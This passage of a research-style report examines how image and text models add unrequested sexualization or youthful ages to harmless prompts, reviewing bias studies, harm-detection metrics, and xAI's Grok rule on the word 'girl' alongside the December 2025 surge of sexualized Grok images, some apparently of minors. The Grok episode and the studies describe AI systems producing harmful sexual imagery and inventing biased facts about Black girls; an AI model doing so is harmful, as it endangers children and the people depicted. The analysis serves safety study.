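In the whole collection, 36% of the pictures show people who look under 25. Among pictures with balloons, the share is 60%. If age and balloons were independent, both shares would be 36%. A bar owner who adds balloons to the prompt to make the poster more cheerful therefore also makes the women younger, without mentioning age. Likewise, if the model happens to start drawing young faces, it becomes more likely to draw balloons behind them.

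Mannering (2023), in *Analysing Gender Bias in Text-to-Image Models using Object Detection*, measured links between gender and objects in Stable Diffusion's images. The prompts mentioned a person and an unspecified object, such as a woman holding "an item", and software identified the objects in 1,000 images. Prompts about men and boys produced 38 ties and 7 handbags, while prompts about women and girls produced 5 ties and 25 handbags. The paired prompts started from the same noise, so the gender word caused the difference. Mannering pooled men with boys and women with girls, so the counts cannot show whether the objects also changed with age.

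A word that describes one thing in a request can also change how the model draws another. When Rassin and colleagues asked DALL-E 2 for a fish and a gold ingot, all 12 images showed a golden fish. None did when they left out the word "gold". Similarly, if a bar owner asks for a picture of women sharing "a young red wine", "young" might also make the women's faces look younger. Nobody appears to have tested that phrase, and newer models may connect adjectives to the right nouns more reliably.

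Georges, the seller of AI safeguards whom Belanger interviewed, gave a more serious example, in which a user wants a picture for a swimming school's advertisement. The training data may link swimming lessons with children, and may link other ordinary words in the request with pictures of adults in revealing clothes. A model that followed both links could combine the age from one group of pictures with the clothing from the other, producing a prohibited image that the user never intended.

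The example is hypothetical, but it requires nothing unusual from the model. The model only needs to make the kind of association that Mannering measured by counting ties and handbags, and to combine things that never appeared together in its training data.

### Women look younger online than they are

If a model fills in an unstated age from its data, the result depends on the ages in that data. In *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models*, Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan (2025) examined nearly 1.4 million images and videos from Google, Wikipedia, IMDb, Flickr and YouTube. They searched for 3,495 social categories, such as "doctor" and "banker", and found that the women in the results appeared younger than the men on every platform.

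People often misjudge ages, so the researchers also used three collections of celebrity photographs for which they could calculate the person's real age when the picture was taken. Women were on average 6.5 years younger than men in the IMDb pictures, 5.4 years younger in Google Images and 3.3 years younger on Wikipedia. The most common age for women was somewhere in the twenties in all three collections. For men, it was about 40 on IMDb and 50 in Google Images.

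The US census shows no such age gap in the workforce as a whole. In sales jobs, women were older than men in every census year that Guilbeault and colleagues checked, yet Google Images showed the men as older. The celebrity figures reflect a real gap, because the film industry does employ younger women. A model trained on those pictures would learn a pattern that is true of films and apply it to other settings, such as wine bars.

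A five-year difference is enough to matter for the poster. If a model would draw men of about 28 for a scene, the same gap would make the women about 23, which is plainly adult but too young for the advertising rule. This is an extrapolation, since Guilbeault and colleagues studied pictures people had put online and did not test image generators. A generator could narrow the gap if its developer balanced the data, or widen it if the model overproduced the most typical faces.

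Developers often use software to score how well an image matches its prompt, but these automated checks may miss the problem. *Prototypicality Bias Reveals Blindspots in Multimodal Evaluation Metrics* (2026) describes how such software can give a higher score to a typical-looking image even when it contradicts the prompt, probably because large collections of pictures and text contain too many typical examples. If most pictures of a girls' night online show women of 22, a poster of 22-year-olds could score well even after the owner has asked for women in their forties.

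People show this bias too. In an experiment with 459 Americans, Guilbeault and colleagues asked some of the participants to find pictures of people in various occupations and then estimate the average age in each occupation. Those who had chosen a picture of a woman gave estimates 5.5 years lower than those who had chosen a picture of a man. A user who repeatedly sees pictures of youthful women may stop noticing how young they look.

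### Ages in stories

A text model also fills gaps, but it can leave a detail open until later in the story. For example, it can describe a girls' night at a wine bar for several pages without giving anyone's age. If one of the friends then mentions her maths homework, the story implies that the characters are schoolgirls, although a check on the opening paragraphs would have found nothing wrong. The model chooses each likely next word based on the prompt and what it has already written, so the remark about homework makes further references to school more likely.

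Guilbeault and colleagues found evidence that text models tend to portray women as younger than men. In GPT-2 Large, an early OpenAI model, social categories more strongly associated with men were also more strongly associated with older age, with a correlation of 0.87. Eight other language models showed the same pattern. The researchers also had ChatGPT, running GPT-4o mini, write 34,560 résumés for people in 54 occupations. They supplied names that people perceive as belonging to similar age groups, so the names should not have suggested that the women were younger. ChatGPT still made the women 1.6 years younger than the men on average and gave them 0.9 years less experience. In a story about a female character who has just left school, a gap of that size could make her under 18. The researchers ran this test in June 2024, and current models may behave differently.

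### Separating children from adult content in the training data

Because learned associations cause these mistakes, one remedy is to change the training data. Developers should remove CSAM from it, but that is not enough. *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation* (2025) explains that a model can combine depictions of children with adult sexual content even if it has never seen abuse material. Image models are also useful because they can combine ideas, which lets them draw an astronaut on a horse without having seen a photograph of one.

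*Safety by Design*, guidance from the child-safety nonprofit Thorn and the nonprofit All Tech Is Human, therefore advises developers to remove images of children from any dataset that includes adult sexual content. A developer could instead remove the adult content and keep the images of children. This seems better for a general-purpose service, because parents, teachers and football coaches have many good reasons to ask for pictures of children, and a model trained without such pictures would draw children badly or not at all.

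There is little evidence on how well the separation works. According to *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation*, nobody had previously assessed whether removing children from training data achieves its purpose. The researchers could not test the prohibited combination itself for legal and ethical reasons, so they used a child wearing glasses as a harmless substitute. They filtered children out of the data and studied whether people could still get the model to produce the substitute. Filtering made direct misuse harder. Because the study looked at people trying to get the combination, it does not show how often an honest user would get it by accident. Accidents should be easier to prevent, since an honest user does not keep rewording the request until something prohibited appears.

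The filter also has to recognize children, and this is hardest with teenagers. If it is strict enough to remove pictures of everyone who might be under 18, it will also remove many pictures of 20-year-old women. A more lenient filter will leave some pictures of 16-year-olds in the data. Where adult sexual content is involved, developers can reasonably choose the strict filter, because losing some lawful pictures is much less serious than what the filter is meant to prevent.

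Separation would do little to fix the wine bar poster, because photographs of 22-year-olds with glasses of wine are lawful and common, and there is no child-safety reason to filter them out. A developer could instead add apparent ages to the captions of ordinary training pictures, so that the model learns to distinguish a woman of 22 from one of 35 when a prompt specifies either age. If a prompt gave no age, the model would still have to fill one in.

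## How often harmless prompts give harmful output

Published rates of harmful images from harmless prompts range from under 1% to 73%. The studies differ in their models, prompts, definitions of harm and use of filters. None of the figures comes from a random sample of what ordinary users type.

### Scoring a picture against its prompt

Hao and colleagues count an image as harm amplification when its harm score exceeds its prompt's by more than a chosen margin. With a margin of 0.2, an image that scores 0.40 from a prompt that scores 0.05 counts as amplification. An image that scores 0.70 from a prompt that scores 0.60 does not, even though it is the more harmful image, because the definition measures how much harm the model added.

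This comparison works only if both scores are on the same scale. One classifier scores the text and another scores the picture, so a 0.4 from the first may not mean the same as a 0.4 from the second. Hao and colleagues offer three ways to handle this.

The distribution method compares each picture with others from prompts with similar text scores. The researchers took 497,157 prompts that people had typed while testing generative products internally, and made four pictures for each with Stable Diffusion 2.1, without safety filters. They sorted the prompts into five groups by text score and found the image score that 95% of each group's pictures fell below. They fitted a straight line through those five values and counted any picture that scored above the line for its group as amplified.

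Even this large collection can't show how often amplification happens, because the method sets its threshold so that about 5% of the pictures exceed it, no matter how safe or dangerous the model is. If a model sexualized most harmless prompts, the threshold would rise, and only the most extreme pictures would exceed it.

The "bucket flip" method sorts the prompt's score and the image's score into the same five equal ranges and counts a pair as amplified if the image falls in a higher range than the prompt. It doesn't need a large collection of pictures, and it suits classifiers that report only "low", "medium" or "high". However, it can count a small rise and miss a larger one. A rise from 0.19 to 0.21 counts because it crosses a boundary, but a rise from 0.21 to 0.39 does not.

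The third method is for researchers who have no safety classifiers. It uses CLIP, an openly available model that converts text and pictures into numbers that can be compared directly. Hao and colleagues chose 15 words for each type of harm and measured how close the prompt and the picture each were, on average, to those words. If the picture was closer than the prompt by more than a set margin, they counted the pair as a harmless prompt with harmful output.

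### Why detection scores are not rates

Hao and colleagues tested the methods on 1,125 pairs of prompts and images. Five or six trained raters judged each prompt and each image separately. A pair counted as amplified if a larger share of raters found harm in the image than in the prompt. This definition is broad, since one rater out of five finding harm in the image is enough if none found it in the prompt.

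Precision is the share of a method's alarms that were correct. Recall is the share of amplified pairs that the method caught.

| Method | Sexual content: precision | Sexual content: recall | Violence: precision | Violence: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distribution | 86.4% | 98.5% | 46.0% | 83.1% |
| Bucket flip | 91.0% | 95.0% | 70.8% | 55.4% |
| CLIP | 58.5% | 92.0% | 32.2% | 56.6% |

All three methods did worse on violence, where more than half of the distribution method's alarms were false. Hao and colleagues suggest that the violence classifiers may be less accurate or the human labels less consistent. The CLIP results are probably somewhat inflated, because the researchers chose the margin that worked best on these same pairs.

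A reader could easily mistake 91% for the share of prompts that go wrong. It is a property of the detector, and it would change if the detector ran on ordinary requests. Suppose that half of the test pairs were amplified, a share invented for illustration. The bucket flip method must then have raised false alarms on about 9.4% of the other half. If only 1% of ordinary requests lead to amplification, the share of requests that it flags will be

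$$0.01 \times 0.95 + 0.99 \times 0.094 \approx 0.103$$

or about 10%, ten times the true rate. A researcher could correct for this, but only by having people label a sample of ordinary requests to learn the false-alarm rate there.

### What a contest can show

The test pairs came from the Adversarial Nibbler contest, which targeted OpenAI's DALL-E 2 and several versions of Stable Diffusion. A contest like this is good at finding rare failures. If a prompt gives a harmful picture once in 50 attempts on average, a contestant who generates 100 pictures has an 87% chance of getting at least one harmful picture. The submission would look the same as one from a prompt that fails every time.

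The pairs are more useful for comparing groups. Hao and colleagues used software to judge the gender of the faces in each image and left out images with no faces or with equal numbers of men and women. Sexual amplification was significantly more common in images that showed mostly women, but there was no significant difference for violence. Contestants chose what to submit, so part of the gap could be because they tended to look for failures in pictures of women. That would not explain why earlier studies with fixed lists of prompts found the same pattern.

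The researchers also tried to trace harm to particular words. For the prompt about a person letting out frustration, they mapped which parts of the image the model had linked to each word, and found that it had linked the blood spatter mainly to "frustration". Another prompt described a man by race and sexual orientation and produced an image of him without a shirt. The map for that image did not reveal the cause, so they changed one word at a time while keeping the same starting noise. Replacing the word for his race made little difference, but replacing the word for his orientation greatly reduced the sexualization.

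This test used a single prompt, so it can't support a general claim about either word. The method is still valuable because if two pictures are generated from the same noise, with prompts that differ in one word, that word must have caused any difference between them.

### Early models and plain prompts

Wolfe, Yang and colleagues (2022) reported the highest published rates in *Contrastive Language-Vision AI Models Pretrained on Web-Scraped Multimodal Data Exhibit Sexual Objectification*. They gave two openly available image generators prompts that stated only an age, from 12 to 18, and whether the person was a girl or a boy. They generated 100 pictures for each prompt and used software to classify each one as sexualized or not. For girls, the software classified up to 73% of one generator's pictures and up to 42% of the other's as sexualized. For boys, the share never exceeded 9%.

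Both generators are obsolete, so these figures cannot show how current services behave. Each figure is also the highest of seven uncertain results, which tends to overstate the true rate. With 100 pictures per prompt, the margin of error around 73% is about nine percentage points. Even so, the gap between girls and boys is too wide to be due to chance.

A classifier might label more pictures of girls as sexualized because it is biased. To check, two of the researchers independently labeled 200 pictures before they saw the classifier's results. The pictures all came from one generator, and the prompts all stated an age of 18.

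| Judge | Female images judged sexualized | Male images judged sexualized |
|---|---|---|
| Software | 47% | 3% |
| First researcher | 75% | 9% |
| Second researcher | 88% | 12% |

The software missed many pictures that both researchers considered sexualized, so the published rates may be too low. It also exaggerated the relative gap between female and male images. Female images were about 16 times as likely to be sexualized by the software's count, but seven or eight times as likely by the researchers' counts. Wolfe and colleagues report high agreement among the software and the two researchers (a Cronbach's alpha of 0.86, where 1 is the maximum), but that statistic reflects whether raters tend to pick out the same pictures, and it can be high even when one of them picks out far fewer.

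For ethical reasons, the researchers did not look at any pictures from prompts with ages under 18, and they withheld the code that could produce such material for legal reasons as well. This was the right decision, but it meant that when the software's rate for one generator was lower at 18 than at the age just below, nobody could check whether the pictures differed or the software had made more mistakes. The check at 18 indirectly supports the results for the lower ages.

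The prompts behind these results stated an age, so "girl" was not ambiguous, and for every age but 18 it referred to a minor. The generators added sexual content to a description that contained none. In the sum over possible ages, the error came entirely from how the models drew a person of a given age.

Wolfe and colleagues also tested CLIP itself on ordinary photographs of men and women in business, medicine and science. In eight of nine versions of CLIP, pictures of businesswomen were more closely associated with sexual descriptions than pictures of businessmen. The version that Hao and colleagues used for their third method showed this bias in all three fields. A detector built on that version could raise more false alarms about pictures of women, unless the bias raised the prompt's score by the same amount.

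Ghosh and Caliskan (2023), in *'Person' == Light-skinned, Western Man, and Sexualization of Women of Color*, asked Stable Diffusion 2.1, another superseded model, for front-facing photographs of people. They used 136 prompts that varied only gender and place, and generated 50 pictures for each prompt. The same kind of classifier gave pictures of women an average score of 0.26 for sexualized content and pictures of men 0.04. Scores for women from several Latin American countries were above 0.6, while those for British women were below 0.2.

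These scores don't show how often the model produced sexualized pictures. An average of 0.26 could mean that a quarter of the pictures were strongly sexualized or that all of them were slightly so. The classifier's probabilities for its five categories should also add up to 1, but for one nationality the reported averages for two of the categories add up to 1.24. The ranking of groups is therefore more reliable than the scores themselves. A count from the same study is easier to interpret. For three Latin American nationalities, the model's own filter blacked out 17 of 150 portraits of women (11%), although the prompts asked only for a face.

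### When the stated age and the apparent age differ

*Adultification Bias in LLMs and Text-to-Image Models* (Castleman and Korolova, 2025) tested whether image models follow the age stated in a prompt equally well for Black and white girls. Adultification is the tendency to see Black girls as older and more mature than white girls of the same age.

Their prompts combined three ages (10, 14 and 18), two races and three adjectives. Each of four models produced 20 images per combination, or 360 images per model. They recruited 192 people in the United States and collected six ratings of every image, including an estimate of the person's age. One of the adjectives was suggestive, so a third of the prompts don't count as harmless here, but the published averages mostly combine all three adjectives.

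The people pictured often looked older or younger than the prompt stated. For one group of prompts that specified 18, a model's pictures had an average apparent age of 15.9. Individual pictures varied more. Among the paper's printed examples, raters put one person described as 18 at nearly 25 and one described as 14 at about 8. A stated age gives the model better information than "girl" does, but it doesn't guarantee that the person will look that age.

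The size of the error also depended on race. At a stated age of 18, two of the models drew Black girls who looked 2.2 and 3.5 years older than the white girls. The differences were smaller at 14 and close to zero at 10. A third model drew Black girls who looked younger than the white girls at 10 and older at 18, and the fourth showed no significant difference at any age. Developers therefore can't apply one correction to every model.

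Raters may have contributed to the gap, as Castleman and Korolova acknowledge, because people also overestimate the ages of real Black children. This possible error by raters matters for finding out what the model drew. It matters less for applying a rule like the advertising code's, which depends on how old a person seems to viewers. Where refusals occurred, they were more closely tied to stated ages than to words that implied the same ages.

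### Newer models

The older studies show that image models could sexualize people without being asked. More recent studies come closer to measuring how often this happens with harmless prompts, though their results differ widely.

In *Erasing 'Ugly' from the Internet*, Dinkar, Jiang and colleagues (2025) generated 5,984 images with two open models, one of which had been trained only on pictures marked as safe for work. Their prompts described a man, a woman or a non-binary person with some feature, such as blue eyes or a big nose. Sixty social media users in the UK, all women or non-binary people, rated 1,200 of the images on a six-point scale from safe for work to not safe for work, with three ratings per image. Of these ratings, 22% fell in the half closer to not safe for work.

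The paper's summary describes this as 22% of images containing explicit content, which is too strong. The question covered nudity and sexualization together, and a rating of four out of six could mean a suggestive pose. For half of the images, the researchers first had a language model expand the prompt into a longer description, with an instruction to ignore its safety training. The two halves did not differ significantly, so the instruction probably does not explain the result.

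Details with no sexual meaning affected the ratings. Prompts that mentioned features often considered unattractive, such as frizzy hair, led to pictures that raters judged more sexualized, whatever the gender of the person described. Raters judged pictures of women from neutral prompts the least sexualized. A filter that looks for alarming words would not flag "frizzy hair".

The same study provides a rare measurement of how often people in generated images look underage when the prompt didn't ask for a child. Raters put the person under 18 in 2.4% of ratings (about 86 of 3,600). Each image had three raters, so the number of images that at least one rater judged to be under 18 is between about 29, if all three agreed each time, and 86, or 7% of the total, if only one did. Some of these images probably came from prompts for a "non-binary person", a phrase that doesn't specify age, and raters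 did judge those pictures to be younger. The rest came from prompts for a "man" or "woman", words that normally refer to adults.

Such pictures would be a bigger problem for the wine bar. Another 34.4% of the ratings put the person between 18 and 25. So over a third of the ratings were in age bands that would worry an advertiser who needs everyone holding a glass to look at least 25, even though the prompts never mentioned youth, parties or girls.

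The lowest rates come from a study of deliberate misuse, *Harmful Content Generation in Text-to-Image Models* (Giakoumoglou, Schinas and Papadopoulos, 2026). It included a control group of 250 pictures made from ordinary news captions, 50 by each of five open models with external filters off. At least four people rated every picture, and even a mild problem counted toward the rates.

| Type of content | Pictures out of 250 | Share |
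|---|---|---|
| Harmful stereotypes | 8 | 3.2% |
| Hate speech | 5 | 2.0% |
| Sexual content | 2 | 0.8% |
| Violence | 1 | 0.4% |
| Self-harm | 0 | 0% |

These counts are so small that one picture noticeably changes the rate. Two pictures with sexual content out of 250 is a rate of 0.8%, but elsewhere the paper gives the rate as 1.2%, which would be three pictures. A count of two is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 0.1% to 2.9%, and the count of zero for self-harm is compatible with a true rate of about 1%.

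The gap between 22% and 0.8% has several likely causes. Dinkar and colleagues asked for full-length photographs of people and described their bodies, whereas a news caption usually describes an event, which implies a setting and suitable clothes. The raters also answered different questions. The 22% is a share of individual ratings, while the 0.8% is a share of pictures, based on averaged scores. A typical prompt for a poster or a birthday card probably falls between a news caption and a description of someone's body.

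Giakoumoglou and colleagues published their measurements in 2026, but they used models from earlier generations, including two that hobbyists had adapted to produce adult content. None of the studies described here tested the image generators that leading developers released in 2026. Newer models may follow instructions better, though that would help less when a prompt doesn't state an age. Commercial services also add filters that the researchers switched off or never had.

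A developer may worry about an error that most users never see, because a low rate can still produce many bad pictures. A hypothetical service that made ten million images a day from harmless prompts, with an error rate of 0.8% before filtering, would generate 80,000 sexual images a day that nobody requested. If its output filter caught 95% of them, users would still receive 4,000 a day.

### Developers' own measurements

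Developers have the best data because they can see real prompts and test the whole service with its filters on. OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (October 2023) treated unrequested sexual content as a separate risk. One evaluation checked whether the output classifier recognized "racy" images. Another measured what percentage of "benign but potentially leading" prompts produced racy or borderline racy images. Early versions of the model could produce such images from them.

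The Decoder's *Prompt transformation makes ChatGPT OpenAI's covert moderator for DALL-E 3* reports that an early version of DALL-E 3 drew a nearly naked man when asked for a person enjoying a leisurely picnic in a park. Hardly any users would expect that prompt to be risky. It leaves clothing unspecified, but most people would see no need to ask for it.

OpenAI's evaluation is closer to the bar owner's situation than a test built from attacks, because its prompts were benign. But the company selected prompts that were likely to produce racy pictures, so the test's percentage would be higher than the rate among all benign prompts. The test is mainly useful for comparing versions of a model. If a new version produces fewer racy pictures from the same prompts, the developer has made progress, whatever the rate is in ordinary use.

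DALL-E 3 is now an old model. The figures OpenAI published in 2025 for GPT-4o image generation came from attack prompts, so they do not show how often harmless prompts produce prohibited images. In ChatGPT Images 2.5, from 2026, a monitor also checks the finished picture. The rate at which the model draws prohibited images can therefore differ greatly from the rate at which users receive them, and a useful report would give both.

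### A comparison with text models

Castleman and Korolova also tested language models by giving each one two girls' first names, one more common among Black girls and the other among white girls, and saying that both students were acting out. The model had to invent a profile for each girl and assign a suspension or a detention. In one result, the model wrote that Latasha had been in a fight that damaged property, while Erin talked back to teachers. It then suspended Latasha and gave Erin a detention. The model had little more than a name to go on when it made up the facts that seem to justify the suspension.

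The researchers measured the difference with the score

$$\text{bias} = \frac{s_B}{n_B} - \frac{s_W}{n_W}$$

where *s* is the number of suspensions and *n* the number of decisions, for Black and white names respectively. A score of 0 means no difference, and a score of 1 means that only the girls with Black names were suspended. Across 240 prompts per model, the four models scored between 0.04 and 0.16, and the lowest score was not statistically significant. If a model suspends exactly one girl in each pair, a score of 0.16 means that it chooses the Black name 58% of the time and the white name 42%.

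The researchers ran these tests between November 2024 and April 2025, so the models are no longer the latest. The larger models showed more bias than the smaller ones, which suggests that greater ability did not remove it. When asked which of two girls had committed an offense, none of the models showed a significant bias against Black names. Castleman and Korolova think developers may have worked harder on reducing bias in criminal cases.

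Image models fill gaps in the same way when they generate a face, but the score does not measure how often text models produce prohibited content. A biased school profile may be unfair without breaking any developer's policy. It may also be harder to notice than a bad picture, because each profile is plausible on its own and the pattern appears only across hundreds of them.

### Separating the word from the picture

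None of these studies isolates an ambiguous word as the cause of harmful output. Their rates combine failures from every cause between the request and the picture. Wolfe and colleagues stated ages in their image prompts, as did Castleman and Korolova, so the meaning of "girl" was clear. Dinkar and colleagues used "man" and "woman". Hao and colleagues changed one word at a time, but only in a single prompt and not with age words.

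To isolate the effect of the word "girls", a researcher could ask for a "girls' night" in a wine bar and a "women's night" in the same bar, start each pair of pictures from the same noise, and have viewers estimate everyone's age. Because the scene contains nothing sexual, the test would avoid the ethical and legal problems that stopped Wolfe and colleagues from looking at their pictures.

It would need a lot of pictures. In the invented example from the discussion of how models fill gaps, 24% of posters broke the rule about looking 25, but 20% would have done so even if the model had never taken "girls" to mean children. The word's contribution was therefore four percentage points. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference that small at the usual 5% significance level, the number of pictures needed for each wording is about

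$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,(0.24 \times 0.76 + 0.20 \times 0.80)}{(0.24 - 0.20)^2} \approx 1{,}700$$

This is 17 times as many as Wolfe and colleagues made for each prompt. Using the same noise for both wordings might reduce the number by removing some of the random variation.

The researcher should record estimated ages as well as whether each poster passed, because two different mistakes could increase the failure rate. "Girls" could make the model draw children in a few pictures, which is a mistake about what the word means, or it could make all the women look two years younger, which is a mistake about how adults look.

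## What developers' written rules tell models to assume

How a model interprets "girl" depends on its training data and on its developer's written instructions. Some of these are in the system prompt, which accompanies every conversation, and others are in longer documents about how the developer wants its models to behave. xAI, the maker of Grok, has written a rule about the word "girl".

### The rule in Grok's system prompt

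xAI publishes the system prompts of its consumer products on GitHub, according to its *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025). In *Safety Instructions*, GitHub user pre63 posted a copy of the prompt for Grok 4 that was last active on 9 December 2025. In this prompt, xAI instructs the model to assume good intent and to avoid worst-case assumptions without evidence. For example, xAI tells the model that "teenage" or "girl" does "not necessarily imply underage" and that AI-generated invoices are not necessarily fraudulent. Belanger reported the same rule about "girl" in January 2026.

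xAI's prompt then lists forbidden activities and tells the model not to assist with queries that "clearly intend to engage in" them. The first three entries protect children by covering CSAM (including fictional depictions), sexual exploitation such as trafficking, and advice on how to solicit children. The same prompt places no restrictions on sexual fiction about adults, so a character's age may be the only difference between a story that xAI allows and one that it forbids. This makes the rule about age words more important than it would be in a service that banned all sexual content.

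xAI apparently left the published text alone for some time after Belanger's article. SourcePulse's *grok-prompts*, a page that tracks the GitHub repository, put the last change at six months earlier in a copy from 31 May 2026. That points to about the end of November 2025. However, the published text may not match what the model receives. In July 2025 the software developer Simon Willison noticed that xAI had blamed a series of antisemitic replies on a line in Grok's system prompt, and that this line appeared nowhere in the history of the published prompts. xAI was updating the repository by hand at the time. The company has also released several newer models since Grok 4, so the rule was in force in late 2025 but may not be today.

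One line in a long prompt can affect what a model does. When xAI put its refusal policy into Grok 4's system prompt, the model reasoned explicitly about the policy and refused many more harmful requests. Newer models may follow such instructions even more closely, including bad ones. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) reports that better instruction-following also made the model more vulnerable to system prompts that encourage misuse. The "girl" rule does not encourage misuse, but a model that follows its prompt closely will also follow any mistakes in it.

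### What the rule gets right

The rule describes English usage correctly. Speakers often use "girl" for adult women, and a model that treated the word as a sign of danger would refuse the bar owner, a bride planning a hen party and anyone asking for a "girl dinner" recipe. It would also insult many users by implying that they had asked for something criminal.

xAI's rule tells the model not to conclude from the word "girl" alone that someone is a child. This is narrower than critics sometimes suggest, because it does not tell the model that a "girl" is an adult. The rule applies only "without evidence," so a model can follow it and still treat the girl as a child if the user mentions that she is twelve or in a school play.

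In addition to this rule, xAI describes separate filters for Grok 4 that reject several classes of harmful request, including requests for CSAM. A company with such filters could reasonably want the chat model itself to be less quick to treat a request as harmful, because a second strict safeguard would refuse more honest users.

But a word that does "not necessarily" mean a minor can still usually mean one. If references to teenagers are spread evenly by age, as assumed earlier, "teenage" would mean someone underage about 71% of the time, and xAI's statement would be true even at 99%. A designer needs to know how likely it is that the person is a child and how bad a mistake would be, and xAI's statement provides neither. xAI also treats "teenage" and "girl" alike, although "teenage" is much stronger evidence of youth.

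The rule also matters most where mistakes are most serious. If a user asks for a picture of a girl on a swing, the model can draw a child or an adult without breaking any policy. Her age matters only when the request involves something forbidden for minors, such as alcohol in the bar owner's case or, at worst, sexual content.

### Doubt about the word and doubt about the user

xAI's two examples look alike, but they involve different kinds of doubt. An honest invoice and a fraudulent one can be identical documents. What makes one of them fraudulent is what the user does with it, so an assumption about the user's intent is relevant, and the model has little else to go on.

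An honest user who writes "girl" may mean a woman of 30 or a child of eight. Assuming that the user is honest does not settle which one they mean, and it does not affect how old the person in the finished picture looks. A sexual image of a child is prohibited content even if the user wanted a picture of an adult.

Suppose that 1,000 people ask for a poster of a girls' night in a wine bar, that 990 of them are honest, and that 24% of the posters show someone who looks too young, as in the earlier invented example. Of the 240 bad posters, about 238 would go to honest users. A model that assumed good intent would be right about 99% of its users, but that would not prevent any of those 238 posters.

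Developers could address the problem more directly with a rule about the picture. For example, they could tell the model to make everyone in a drinking scene look clearly over 25 unless the user has asked for a family celebration. Such a rule would work equally well for honest and dishonest users because the model would not have to tell them apart.

In Grok's case, the rule would also have to affect the image generator. xAI describes Grok 4.20 as a model that produces text and calls a separate tool, Grok Imagine, to make pictures. If Grok 4 worked the same way, its system prompt could influence whether the chat model passed on a request and how it worded the description, but it could not directly influence the faces in the picture. If the chat model passed on the word "girl" unchanged, the image model would determine the age. According to pre63's copy, xAI also told Grok 4 to ask for confirmation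 before generating an image, but a user can confirm that they want a picture without saying how old anyone in it should be.

### What counts as clear intent

Georges, who sells AI safeguards, objected that "clear intent" gives a model little guidance. His objection has force because the standard does not specify how clear the intent must be, or whether a model should judge it from one message or the whole conversation. xAI does address mixed evidence in the prompt, telling the model to answer queries that do not show clear intent.

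xAI has acknowledged part of the difficulty. In the Grok 4 model card, xAI writes that models see only limited context, which often makes it difficult to tell malignant intent from "mere curiosity". The company draws the conclusion that the model should decline only when the intent is clear. This is a reasonable response to uncertainty about a user who asks how a crime works, since most people who ask are curious and a general answer does little damage. It is a weaker response when the output itself may be illegal.

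Someone who wants forbidden material and knows about the rule will hide that intent, and an honest user has no such intent to show, so neither request meets the standard's condition for refusal. The model goes ahead with both, and the result depends on what it happens to produce and on any later check.

Read literally, even the ban on CSAM in xAI's prompt applies only to queries clearly intended to create or distribute it. xAI presumably did not mean to permit CSAM that a user requested unclearly or did not request at all. Its acceptable use policy prohibits the sexualization of children, according to Bloomberg Law's *Grok Makes Sexual Images of Kids as Users Test AI Guardrails (2)* (2026). But the prompt also tells the model not to enforce additional content policies, so a model that followed it literally would have no rule against producing a prohibited picture in response to a harmless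 request.

In defense of the standard, any rule about intent has unclear cases. Requiring certainty that users are innocent would be much worse, because every user would have to prove claims such as running a wine bar. The objection is much weaker when intent is one test among several than when it is the only test.

### The events of December 2025 and January 2026

In late December 2025, many people on the social network X began asking Grok for sexualized pictures. Common Sense Media's *Grok by xAI* describes how users could tell the @grok account to edit photographs of real people, and the results included images of minors. On 2 January 2026, Bloomberg Law reported that Grok had published images of minors in minimal clothing, which were later removed. xAI limited image generation to paying users on 9 January, and Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok over the next two days. X publicly held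 users responsible, and lawsuits followed.

Common Sense Media's *Grok and @grok on X* gives an average of nearly 6,700 sexually suggestive or "nudifying" requests an hour by early January. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, which campaigns against online abuse, estimated that Grok had produced about 3 million sexualized images in eleven days, or more than 11,000 an hour, and that about 23,000 of them appeared to show children.

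The Center based its estimate on a random sample of 20,000 images out of about 4.6 million. The figure of 23,000 therefore corresponds to only about 100 images in the sample. Because of chance alone, the true number could be anywhere from about 18,000 to 28,000, and mistakes in judging age could widen that range. Chance affects the estimate of 3 million much less, because it corresponds to about 13,000 sampled images.

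AI Forensics, a European nonprofit that investigates algorithms, examined about 20,000 Grok images from the last week of December. Just over half showed people in minimal clothing, and about 2% showed someone who appeared to be 18 or younger. The Center's 23,000 images are 0.5% of all the images from the period it studied. The 2% and 0.5% figures are compatible because AI Forensics covered different days, included people who looked exactly 18, and did not limit its count to sexualized images.

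These numbers measure how much harmful material Grok produced, but not how much the "girl" rule contributed. Many of the requests explicitly told Grok to alter a photograph of a real person. The photograph showed the person's age and the user stated the change they wanted, so Grok had no ambiguous age word to interpret, and a better rule about "girl" would not have stopped those edits. The broader instruction to assume good intent could have made Grok more willing to carry them out, but the counts do not show whether it did.

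The @grok account may not have been using this rule. SourcePulse lists separate prompts for the chat assistant and for the bot on X, and pre63's copy appears to be for the chat assistant. The timing also does not suggest that the rule caused the surge. The rule was in place by 9 December, but the surge came at the end of the month, after a sudden change in what users were asking for.

xAI could measure the rule's effect by running innocent requests like the bar owner's with and without that line in the prompt, then comparing how often the model refused and how old the people in the pictures looked. xAI has already compared Grok 4 with and without its whole refusal policy, so testing a single line should not be difficult.

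### How xAI's frameworks changed

xAI also sets out its approach to intent in a public framework about severe risks, which it has revised twice. In the version of 20 August 2025, xAI (2025) described its most basic safeguard as training and instructing its models to decline requests that show "clear intent to engage in criminal activity", provided that the crime could seriously harm other people. In the version of 30 December, xAI (2025) kept that sentence word for word.

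xAI published the December document while sexualized images were spreading on X. In it, the company said that Grok's public presence on X helped it find risks, because it could observe what happened there and respond rapidly. The limit on image generation came ten days after the date on the document.

By 30 June 2026, xAI (2026) had changed the sentence to "clear intent to engage in criminal or dual-use activity". "Dual-use" work, such as research on viruses, has both legitimate and harmful applications. The new version still requires clear intent, but it covers more kinds of crime because it drops the words about severe harm. Read literally, it would also have the model refuse a great deal of ordinary science, but it appears in a part of the framework about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, where a narrower reading makes more sense.

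None of the three frameworks mentions CSAM. xAI wrote them mainly for disasters, so the omission doesn't show that the company had no policy on it. The August version focused on events with more than a hundred deaths or over $1 billion in damage, and the December version used a definition from California law that starts at more than 50 people killed or seriously injured. No single picture could reach either threshold. The omission still matters in practice because both 2025 versions set numerical conditions for releasing a model, such as answering fewer than one in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, but none for child safety.

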